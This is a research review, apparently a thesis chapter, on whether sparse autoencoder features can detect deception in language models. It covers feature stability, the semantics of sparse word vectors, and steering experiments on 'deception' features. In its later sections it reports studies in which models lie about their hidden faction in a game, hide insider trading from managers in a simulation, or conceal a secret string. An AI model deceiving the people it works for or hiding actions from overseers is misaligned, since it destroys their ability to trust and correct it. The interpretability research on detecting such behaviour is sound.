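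A sparse autoencoder starts training from random values, and different starting values can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared pairs of dictionaries that differed only in these values, in effect applying Goddard's test for rival sets of semantic primes. With 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, only 30 per cent had a match in the other dictionary. With about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent did. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

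Many features with no match in another training run were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature would reappear if training were repeated. The share of matching features also fell as the dictionaries grew. The atomic theory can partly account for this, because larger dictionaries contain more rare features, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training will recover those. The number of matching features can still grow when their share falls.

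In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This average is the fairer comparison with the 30 and 42 per cent above, although Paulo and Belrose used different models and a stricter definition of a match.

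The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their labels more often referred to fragments of words. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their rarity. This pattern fits the idea that dictionaries recover common features first. If they do, they might not reliably recover features for deception, which may be rare in the training text but important to an auditor.

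More training reduced the instability, but about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. A dictionary trained with the ordinary penalty on total strength had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions accounted for only 83 per cent of the variance instead of 89. So agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found the right parts. Dorrell's results suggest that the same penalty could produce the same merged feature every time.

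Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from separate runs occupied much the same region of activation space. In an artificial test, they placed 20 known features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but found different directions within it, and each direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If the elements of a lie shared a small region like this, two auditors might find different "deception" features without either making a mistake.

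The definition of a match in all these comparisons may be too loose. The researchers generally count two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. A feature that merges two perpendicular components equally has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each, so it could count as a match for either. An equal merger of three perpendicular components has a similarity of only 0.58 with each and would not match any of them. A "persistent" direction for false belief might therefore be a mixture of false belief and intent in the larger dictionary. Comparing the texts that activate the features, as Peng and colleagues also did, is a better check.

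### Unstable sets and curved concepts

An auditor could look for a whole set of active features instead of relying on one, but some of those features may turn off when the context changes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether such sets behave like lists of components. If they do, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should add features for "yellow" and keep those for "shovel". Sufficiently large dictionaries behaved this way on artificial data. In real models, some of the noun's features became inactive when compatible adjectives came before it, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Similarly, describing a lie as polite or desperate might turn off some of its component features, and an auditor who required the complete set to be active could then miss it.

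Bolik and colleagues also compared features with people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category. They counted the active features that a word such as "robin" shared with the category word "bird". Across most categories, this count had almost no correlation with human rankings. This is evidence against a simple version of the prototype prediction, in which typical cases share more features with the concept. It is weaker evidence against family resemblance, because Rosch and Mervis compared the members of a category with one another, not with the category word. Counting shared features also ignores how strongly each one activates.

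Some concepts may not be made of separate directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it can't be separated into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperature, colours and days of the week along curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday gradually changed the model's answers.

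A dictionary can represent such a curve with a small group of features that are active together, or with features that each respond to one section of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two approaches, often with redundant features. They suggest that this explains some of the instability between runs, since a curve can be divided up in many equally good ways. It could also explain why steering with a single feature often works poorly, because such steering pushes the activation off the curve.

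Degrees of belief could plausibly have this shape. Suppose a model places them on a half-circle, with certainty that a statement is true at (1, 0), complete doubt at (0, 1) and certainty that it is false at (−1, 0). "Probably false" would be at about (−0.71, 0.71). The features for doubt and certain falsity can rebuild that point at strength 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. A separate feature for "probably false" needs a strength of only 1, so adding one lowers the penalty. The feature for certain falsity could then be inactive when a speaker thinks a statement is only probably false, a belief that Carson considers enough for a lie. A linear probe pointing towards (−1, 0) would still order the four states correctly.

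Peng and colleagues don't think curves refute the atomic theory. In their dictionaries, small sets of features whose strengths varied together reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colours. On that account, the curve comes from how the features combine, and the features can still be separate directions. An auditor would have to interpret the features as a group, because no single one would give the speaker's degree of belief.

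## What sparse word representations learned from text contain

Researchers built sparse dictionaries for single words about a decade before they built them for language models. Theories of word meaning apply more directly to the older dictionaries because each word vector represents one word, whereas a language model's activation vector depends on all the text so far. A theory about the parts of the meaning of "bachelor" therefore also predicts what the vector for "bachelor" should contain.

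A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. GloVe and word2vec are two widely used programs that learn word vectors. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) examined one position in the GloVe vectors where "mathematics" had an extreme value. The words with the most extreme values at that position were "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

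### Three early methods

In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding. It starts from a table of how often words occur together and represents each word by positive strengths on a few directions from a shared set. Subramanian and colleagues defend using only positive strengths because people describe things by the properties they have. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges but wouldn't say that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

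Componential analysis needs negative information. For the feature "believes it false", an honest mistake gets a minus, while a bluff gets a zero because a bluffer doesn't have to say anything false. A non-negative dictionary would give both a strength of zero, so an inactive feature could mean either "absent" or "unspecified".

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors. Their method searches for the dictionary and the strengths that minimise

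Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

Here xᵢ is the original vector for word i, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and aᵢ lists the word's strength on each direction. The first two terms are the squared error and the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. The third term penalises long directions. Without it, the method could halve the second term without changing the rebuilt vectors, by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength.

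This method searches for the best strengths for each word, whereas an autoencoder's encoder computes them in one step. Faruqui and colleagues used 3,000 directions for GloVe, and 91 per cent of the strengths were zero. The average word therefore had about 270 active features, close to the number per token in the much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

They also made a binary version by replacing every non-zero strength with 1, so each feature was either present or absent for a given word. On average across seven language tasks, the binary vectors scored 4.8 points higher than the original ones and 0.6 points higher than the graded sparse ones. Grindrod doubted that *royal* means anything at half strength, and the results suggest that a word's strengths add little once one knows which features are active. But when hundreds of features are active, similarity between words can still vary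 by degree, because two words can share more or fewer features.

The third method, SPINE, is a sparse autoencoder of the kind used today. Subramanian and colleagues trained it on the vectors of 15,000 words with a dictionary of 1,000 features. They limited each feature's strength z to between 0 and 1 and added a penalty of z(1 − z), which is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is one half. The penalty pushes strengths towards the all-or-nothing values that componential analysis assumes, so finding such values after training is no evidence for the theory.

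### The word-intrusion test

All these methods aim to produce features that people can interpret. The usual check is the word-intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised for topic models in 2009 and which *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the *de facto* evaluation of interpretability. The experimenter shuffles the four words that score highest on a feature with a fifth that scores low on it, then asks a person to pick the odd one out. In one of Faruqui and colleagues' sets, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Random guessing finds the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

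Adly Templeton, later the first author of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, ran the test in *Word Equations* (2020) on a dictionary whose directions were the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, so every feature already had a label. The table gives the percentage of intruders that people found in each study.

| Study | Word vectors | Original vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | The study's own method |
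| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four kinds | 57 | 71 | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26 | 42 | 75 |
| Templeton | FastText | 31 | 77 | 80, or 84 when people saw the label |

Sparse features score higher than the original numbers in every row, but scores for the same method range from 28 to 77. Several differences between the studies could explain this range. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the features whose values varied most across the vocabulary, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random. Subramanian and colleagues also cut the dictionary they compared against to 1,000 features to match their own, and chose their own settings using an automatic measure of how well a feature's top words belong together. A single intrusion score is therefore not very informative without a comparison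 from the same experiment.

A high score also doesn't show why the words belong together. They may be synonyms, members of a category, words from one topic or words that share a semantic component. The test may even give real components low scores, because a component applies across topics and its top words may have little else in common. Suppose a feature for *male* had the top words "uncle", "stallion", "monk" and "waiter", and the intruder was "duchess". Many people would pick "stallion" because it is the only animal.

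### Topics, neighbours and a few components

The learned features mostly look like topics or groups of similar words. In one of Faruqui and colleagues' sparse dictionaries, a feature with the top words "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief" seems to be about injuries. Another has "relationships, connections, identity, relations", which are near-synonyms apart from "identity". A feature with "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach" seems to mix sport with travel.

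"Bachelor", Katz and Fodor's favourite example, is among the top words of a SPINE feature that also has "university, professor, graduate, degree". The feature reflects the academic degree sense, one of the four senses in Katz and Fodor's analysis, and has more to do with campuses than with being male or unmarried.

Templeton's dictionary makes it easy to see what has replaced the components, because each word becomes a sum of other words. A componential analyst would write "heroine" as *hero* plus *female*. In the dictionary, leaving out grammatical entries and small terms, it is

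heroine ≈ 0.66 hero + 0.35 protagonist + 0.14 actress + 0.13 girl

"Actress" and "girl" supply something female, but only along with acting and youth. Other sums contain no plausible parts. For example, "carbon" is 0.79 "nitrogen" plus smaller amounts of "fossil", "wood" and "greenhouse", but people use "nitrogen" and "carbon" in similar sentences, and nitrogen is not a part of carbon.

"Admire" is one of the few words for an attitude in Templeton's random sample of 25. Its equation is mostly "admirable" and "magnificent", but includes 0.16 of "criticize". The equation for "conflict" includes 0.4 of "peace". Opposites occur in the same contexts, so a dictionary learned from contexts tends to group them. This is a serious problem for deception, since "lie" and "truth" also occur together, and a feature that responds to both would be of little use to an auditor.

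Yet the original word vectors do contain something like components. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is famously close to "queen". If a dictionary had features for *royal*, *adult*, *male* and *female*, the sum would work out exactly:

(royal + adult + male) − (adult + male) + (adult + female) = royal + adult + female

Templeton tested sparse vectors on a standard set of analogies of this form, many of them grammatical. The original vectors scored 88 per cent. A sparse version with 127 active features per word scored 50 per cent, but the vectors rebuilt from it scored 83. The rebuilt vectors therefore still contain the contrasts, but the dictionary doesn't represent them consistently across word pairs. Faruqui and colleagues' method, which learns its directions freely, scored 65 per cent. Part of the loss may come from noise in comparing sparse vectors. Even so, a researcher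 who looked only at the list of features would underestimate how much componential structure the vectors contain.

### Word senses as atoms

Some words have parts of a different kind. "Tie" can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening, but a word-vector program gives it one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, show that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

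v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie, clothing) + α₂v(tie, match) + …

The argument starts from a model of text in which a slowly changing topic makes some words more likely than others. Under this model, one can compute a word's vector by averaging the vectors of its neighbours over all its occurrences and then applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. If 60 per cent of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing and 40 per cent about matches, the overall average is 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the match average, and the linear transformation preserves those weights.

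To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words by replacing two unrelated words with one new token throughout Wikipedia. With ten such pairs, the learned GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted sums, where 1 means an exact match in direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

A single vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the senses of "tie" can't be recovered from "tie" alone. The solution was to make all words share about 2,000 directions and let each word use at most five. Arora and colleagues call these directions atoms of discourse. For "tie", the nearest words to the five atoms begin as follows:

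- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last atom is probably an error. They say such errors are common in a word's last one or two atoms. Runs from different random starting points recovered a large fraction of the same atoms.

They also devised a "police lineup" test for 200 ambiguous words. The program is given a word and 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and has to pick out the real ones. When it picked four, 65 per cent of its choices were correct and it found 75 per cent of the real senses. Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English performed similarly. The two figures were 25 and 28 points lower when Murphy and colleagues' 2012 vectors replaced the usual ones. The scoring used each word's own vector as well as its atoms, because 2,000 atoms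 are too coarse to distinguish every sense.

These atoms are unlike both Fodor's atoms and semantic components. The parts of "tie" are alternatives, only one of which normally applies to any one use of the word, whereas the parts of "lie", as traditionally defined, are conditions that must all hold. Sparse coding would write both as a sum, which doesn't show whether its terms are alternatives or conditions. If "lie" behaves like "tie", its first split would probably separate telling untruths from lying down. That split might help an auditor discard false alarms, but it doesn't divide deception into parts.

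### Properties that people list

Psychologists have collected another kind of description by asking people to list or rate the properties of things. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) compare three such collections, known as semantic feature norms:

| Collection | Words | Properties | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McRae and colleagues (2005) | 541 concrete nouns | 2,526, listed by participants | A brush "has bristles" |
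| Buchanan and colleagues (2019) | Over 4,000, including verbs and abstract words | 3,981, reduced to single words | "Found in kitchens" becomes "found" and "kitchen" |
| Binder and colleagues (2016) | 535 | 65, fixed in advance by the researchers and rated by participants | "Song" might rate high for hearing and low for vision |

The McRae norms have almost five times as many properties as nouns. When people choose the properties themselves, the list grows faster than the vocabulary. Componential analysis was appealing because a small set of components was supposed to describe a large vocabulary, and three components were enough for six kinship terms. Only the Binder ratings have a short list of properties, which was written by researchers.

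The McRae and Buchanan norms also resemble learned dictionaries in that most words have a value of zero for most properties. But the norms describe the object a word names, as in "has bristles", whereas "nitrogen" in the sum for "carbon" reflects the words that "carbon" appears with in text.

The McRae norms are of little use for analyzing "deceive" because they contain only concrete nouns. People can list the properties of a brush by imagining one, but a deception often looks exactly like an honest conversation. It is a deception because of the relation between what one person believes and what another person comes to believe. The Buchanan norms cover verbs and abstract words, but splitting answers into single words discards such relations. "Says what she believes is false" and "falsely believes what she says" would both be reduced to roughly *say*, *believe* and *false*, though only the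 first describes a liar. The Binder attributes seem too coarse, since ratings for broad domains of experience could show that lying involves speech and other people, but promising involves them too.

Chronis and colleagues trained programs to predict these properties from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model. They tested the programs on ambiguous nouns left out of training, such as "hose", which can mean a garden hose or leggings. On the McRae norms, the best programs reached an average precision of 0.50. That is high for this task, because a program is often marked wrong for predicting a true property that nobody listed, such as a cat having teeth. The programs learned from labelled examples, as linear probes do, so their success doesn't show that a dictionary would have features for these properties.

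A second experiment is relevant to the problem of Anna and Ben, where the same components describe a lie or an honest reassurance depending on who believes what. The properties predicted for a noun were more typical of an agent when the noun was the subject of a sentence than when it was the object. BERT's activations for a word therefore contain some information about the word's role in the sentence, unlike a fixed word vector. But acting and being acted on are much simpler than believing and being made to believe, and the method distinguished senses less well for abstract words than for concrete ones.

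### Hierarchies in newer dictionaries

A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, so its first layer is a set of word vectors. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that sums of a few directions fitted these vectors much better than they fitted random vectors from a bell-shaped distribution. They found the same sparse structure in every layer of four BERT models, most strongly in the first and last layers. The results for word vectors therefore probably carry over best to the layers where a model has used context least. It would have to use later layers to work out what a speaker believes.

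If dictionaries contain semantic components, their features should form hierarchies, with the *bird* feature active for every robin. Peng and colleagues found such families in very large dictionaries for text embeddings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for them in image models. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active whenever the specific one was. About a third of the features in a standard dictionary fitted into a hierarchy, but most designs produced only two levels. A design that has to rebuild each image with several different numbers of active features produced up to about six.

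The links in these hierarchies follow several relations. Under *birds*, this deeper dictionary had various kinds of bird, but also angels, presumably because of their wings. Under *chickens*, it had roosters and hens, but also eggs. Under *pool*, it had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The image model had learned from captions, and Grandien and colleagues attribute this last group to the shared word. The dictionary therefore combined two senses of "pool" that Arora and colleagues' method is designed to separate.

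They also found a milder form of feature absorption, in which a general and a specific feature were both active but the general one tended to be weaker where the specific one was stronger. A threshold on a general feature might therefore miss the clearest cases of a specific kind. These results are for pictures, which seldom show whether someone is lying.

None of these studies tested for Wierzbicka's semantic primes. Templeton's method could be adapted to do so by allowing only the words for the 60 or so primes as directions. But 60 directions span at most 60 of a word vector's 300 dimensions, so they could not rebuild most words exactly, whatever the words mean. Goddard would not expect them to, since an explication depends on its grammar and a sum of vectors has no grammar. A fairer test would use whole sentences in several languages and check whether features for KNOW and WANT activate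 on words whose explications contain those primes.

### Prototype language models

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build the dictionary into the language model. Before each prediction, the largest version of their model, PRISM, compares its final activation vector with 16,384 learned directions called prototypes and keeps at most 32 of the most similar. It predicts from a sum of these, plus whatever the sum does not capture. Training also pulls each prototype towards real activation vectors, so that researchers can explain a prototype by showing the training texts closest to it.

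A prototype in this sense is the centre of a cluster of contexts, and need not be the central case of any category. One responds to phrases such as "streams, ponds, and" by making "rivers" and "lakes" more likely. Another completes "San" with "Francisco" or "Diego". A third is labelled "psychological concepts", but its examples are phrases such as "aims to build a sense of", which it completes with "purpose", "belonging" or "ownership". It seems to capture which words follow "a sense of". A prototype labelled "deception" could similarly turn out to complete "a pack of" with "lies".

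These models also don't show that language models form prototypes by themselves. In a small version, the pull towards real activations raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest activation from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction error hardly changed (1.244 to 1.251). Training a model to predict text well therefore doesn't determine which kind of dictionary it will contain. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to a model after ordinary training, the similarity reached only 0.47.

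One of their experiments is closer to an auditor's problem. A keyword search found 86 prototypes associated with sexual content. Suppressing all of them reduced the average sexual-content rating from 0.67 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 2, without lowering text quality. The broad category was therefore spread over many narrow units, which researchers could still control as a group. The keyword search was possible because sexual content has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas a lie such as "The brakes are sound" contains no word that would point to a deception prototype.

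### Which theory fits which words

Of the linguistic positions, family resemblance fits the lexical evidence best, especially for concrete nouns and words tied to a topic. Their features overlap in many ways, but few look like conditions that every member of a category meets. Faruqui and colleagues found that three animal words shared 102 of 500 features, while three city names shared few. A feature for *city* could have been active for all three city names, though names may be a special case because they hardly have definitions.

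Some of this pattern comes from the method. As Arora and colleagues point out, sparse coding is a form of clustering in which each word can belong to several clusters, so it would have found clusters of some kind anyway. It could have found a cluster of all male words, but in the published examples it mostly found topics. The resemblance also differs from the one Rosch and Mervis measured. Their participants listed attributes of chairs and telephones, whereas a word vector records which words people use around "chair" and "telephone".

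Componential analysis fits better for words in regular pairs, such as "king" and "queen", whose vectors preserve the contrast even if no single feature represents it. Ambiguous words split into their senses, which is consistent with every theory. Some words have almost no parts in Templeton's dictionary, which gives atomism some support. For example, "structure" is represented as 0.91 "structures". But this may only mean that the dictionary happened to contain a near-synonym.

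The evidence on "deceive" and other words about mental states is too thin to favour any theory. It does suggest that a dictionary could separate "lie" from "mistake" without a feature for the difference that matters, which is what the speaker believed. People accuse others of lying and apologise for mistakes, so features for accusation and apology could be enough.

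## Dictionary features labelled as deception: when they activate and what changing them does

A feature labelled "deception" may activate only on text about deception, not when the model itself deceives. To check this, researchers have got models to say false things, looked at which features were active, and changed those features to see whether the model stopped.

### How a feature gets its label

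Most labels come from a language model that summarises the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the usual check on such a label as steering with the feature at one typical strength and seeing whether the output fits the label.

The model that writes the label is given only the text, so it can't take into account whether a statement was true or what the speaker believed unless the surrounding words reveal it. Suppose a feature were active exactly when someone was lying. The texts that activate it most strongly might include "The brakes are sound", "I was at home all evening" and "All the tests passed", and its label might be "reassuring statements". A feature for accusations of lying would activate most strongly on texts full of words like "fraud" and "betrayed", and its label would be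 "deception". An auditor who searched the labels for "deception" would find the feature for accusations and miss the one for lying.

Labels also describe what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does. Dana Arad and colleagues, cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, found that a feature rarely scores well both at responding to a concept in the input and at producing it in the output.

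### Lying in a hidden-role game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and has to give a speech in the sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president, but two of them have asked it directly which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying in speeches but include a statement that nobody enforces this.

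All 38 models in the study lied about their faction at least once. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time, while Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the rates are rough.

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked up features in a public, automatically labelled dictionary. Four features were inactive during most of the lies, although they were labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The same four were inactive in selected examples of a simulated stockbroker hiding insider trading from its managers.

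This evidence is thin because DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation values and no comparison with honest speeches. The secrecy feature may have been active only because the game is about secrets. It is also unclear at which tokens the researchers measured the features. A feature for the topic of deception would probably be active somewhere in the full prompt, which describes the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", but Gemma played a shortened version. An appendix lists two of the four silent features as "consistently flagged", which could mean either that a keyword search of the labels found them or that they were active during the lies.

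It is also doubtful that the model deceived anyone. The user assigned the role in the prompt, and the players who hear the speech don't exist. The traditional definition of lying excludes actors, and a model asked to play a villain, and to play "ruthlessly to win", may be more like an actor than a liar. A feature that tracked real attempts to mislead a user would correctly stay inactive here.

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the steering experiments on a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, using a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B from the interpretability company Goodfire. They tried more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, identity and concealment, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully amplified). Despite these changes, the model, which was secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a feature for bananas did keep bananas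 out of the text, so the method worked for at least one topic.

An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, but the replies lost much of their coherence.
- Amplifying a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest. No other feature did this.

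A feature labelled as grammatical therefore produced more confessions than any feature labelled as deception. With so few trials, partial effects would also be easy to miss. If suppressing a feature cut the rate of lying from 100 to 80 per cent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing lies in all five trials (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results when they ignored the labels. They ran Llama on 149 versions of the insider-trading scenario and plotted the activations of all the features together. The plots separated cases where the model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. However, the model could have made the trade without lying, so the separation may reflect trading rather than deception. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", which is consistent with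 this explanation.

### Steering the same model on factual questions

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found large effects when they changed Goodfire's features for the same Llama model. They chose features for deception and role-play, with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they picked two to four features at random and either suppressed them all (between −0.6 and −0.4) or amplified them all (between 0.4 and 0.6).

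Berg and colleagues were mainly interested in when models claim to be conscious. After a prompt to focus on its own focus, the model produced such claims in 96 per cent of trials with the features suppressed and 16 per cent with them amplified. They then used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions. With suppression, 44 per cent of answers were truthful, compared with 20 per cent with amplification, and suppression did better in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They suggest that the features may belong to a general axis of honesty, which is close to what an auditor hopes to find.

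That interpretation depends on the unsteered model's score, which the paper doesn't report. If it was 0.30, suppression made the model more truthful, but if it was 0.60, both changes lowered its score and amplification lowered it more. The paper also reports no comparison with randomly chosen features. A language model graded the answers and could only choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", so it may have marked confused answers as deceptive. A false answer on TruthfulQA also isn't necessarily a lie, since the steered model may have learned the misconception.

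The reported statistics are also slightly inconsistent. If each of 817 questions gets a score between 0 and 1 under both conditions, means of 0.44 and 0.20 imply a paired *t* statistic of about 9 or more, but Berg and colleagues report 6.76. The difference would be highly significant with either value, but the means may be averages over something other than individual questions.

Amplifying the features seems to have put the topic of pretence into some replies. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it wrote "My words are a fabrication of awareness." On another set of prompts, the average toxicity rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.05 under amplification and 1.00 under suppression. Berg and colleagues see no systematic effect in these ratings, and there were only 20 trials, but the difference is a reason to doubt that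 the features affect only honesty.

### Can both steering results be right?

Both studies used a feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In the game, the model lied both when this feature was fully suppressed and when it was fully amplified. Berg and colleagues list it among six features that increased claims of consciousness when suppressed and reduced them when amplified.

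The simplest explanation is that amplifying these features makes answers worse, while suppressing them does little. Berg and colleagues compared suppression with amplification, so damage from amplification could account for the whole gap on TruthfulQA. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly tried to stop lies through suppression, which had little effect. One of their examples fits this explanation well: the model produced incoherent text when a feature labelled "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" was amplified, and an ordinary lie when it was suppressed.

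The tasks could also explain the difference. The game's prompt strongly favours one particular lie, so a small nudge towards honesty might never change the answer. On some TruthfulQA questions, the model is presumably about as likely to give a true answer as a false one, and the same nudge could change enough of those answers to move the average.

Berg and colleagues also steered with several features together, while most of the attempts in the game seem to have changed one feature at a time. If several features can each support a lie, suppressing one leaves the others in place. The only suppression that stopped any lies in the game involved three features, although the loss of coherence makes that result hard to interpret.

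The two papers may not mean the same thing by "suppression". DeLeeuw and colleagues describe −1 as switching a feature off completely, which would change nothing if the feature was already inactive. Berg and colleagues describe adding a multiple of the feature's direction, which changes the activation vector whether or not the feature was active. Both used Goodfire's tools, so the operation was probably the same, but if the first description is accurate, the failure in the game would be unsurprising.

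Damage from amplification seems the most likely of these explanations because it requires no assumption about honesty. Researchers could test it by steering the same features at the same strengths on both tasks, then comparing the results with those from the unsteered model and from steering random features.

### Features chosen because they change an answer

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used labels to find candidate features in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but kept a feature only if steering with it changed the model's answer. They found the features with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one step of the model's computation from that step's input instead of rebuilding a single activation vector. This lets researchers trace which features influence which others.

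Lim and colleagues used 100 prompts, each containing a secret string, an instruction to the model to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. They started from words such as "private" and "hidden", traced their influence to features for concealment, secrecy or negation, and tested each feature by steering. The resulting list has 112 entries but only 108 different features, because three appear more than once. One of these appears as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Only two labels mention deception, while ten mention revealing or disclosing things.

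Turning down the ten features that occurred most often made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the string in 21 per cent of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it, so strengthening these features doesn't consistently make the model more secretive.

Two of the ten features, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", seemed especially important. Turning down both exposed every secret, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent for pairs of the other eight.

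The comparison groups make these results look stronger than they are. Lim and colleagues compared the top ten features with 100 groups of ten from the rest of the same list, but they had already selected every feature on that list for changing answers. The experiment therefore can't show that the top ten matter more than arbitrary features. According to the paper's formula, steering changed each feature by five times its existing strength, so a feature at zero stayed at zero, and groups of rarely active features had less chance to affect anything. The p-values also look too small. Beating 100 control groups gives a p-value of about 0.01, and beating 28 pairs gives about 0.03, but the paper reports values below 0.001 for both.

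Keeping a password secret on instruction is also hardly deception. A model that replies "I can't tell you that" withholds information without creating a false belief. The features may well control secrecy in this task, as their labels suggest, and the feature active in the hidden-role game was also a secrecy feature. But both studies used prompts about keeping secrets, so this agreement is only weak evidence about lies that don't involve a secret.

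In a smaller experiment, *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception features from DistilGPT-2, a very small and old model. Kapelko scored the model's features on 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, deleted up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, retrained the model on the deceptive statements, and repeated this ten times. The deceptive behaviour came back after every round. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

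Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network, but retraining on false statements would probably teach the model to produce them again anyway. Most of the rise in perplexity also came during retraining, and Kapelko did not compare the results with deleting random features. The score divides a feature's maximum activation on deceptive text by its average activation on truthful text. A feature unrelated to deception would therefore score about 100 if, in both sets, it reached a strength of 10 in one text out of 100 and was inactive in the rest.

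### Features that flip with the instruction

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for any features that changed when a model was told to deceive, regardless of how those features were labelled. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false. One prompt told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, another told it to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, and a third gave neither instruction. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 per cent under the honest prompt to 10 per cent under the dishonest one.

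Long and colleagues averaged each feature's activation just before the answer. In Llama, the averages for the honest and dishonest prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 of 32, while those for the honest and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer. The researchers then selected the two features in each layer that differed most between prompts. Several were active mostly under one prompt, including one in layer 16 that was active almost only under the honest prompt and one in layer 32 that was active mainly under the dishonest prompt.

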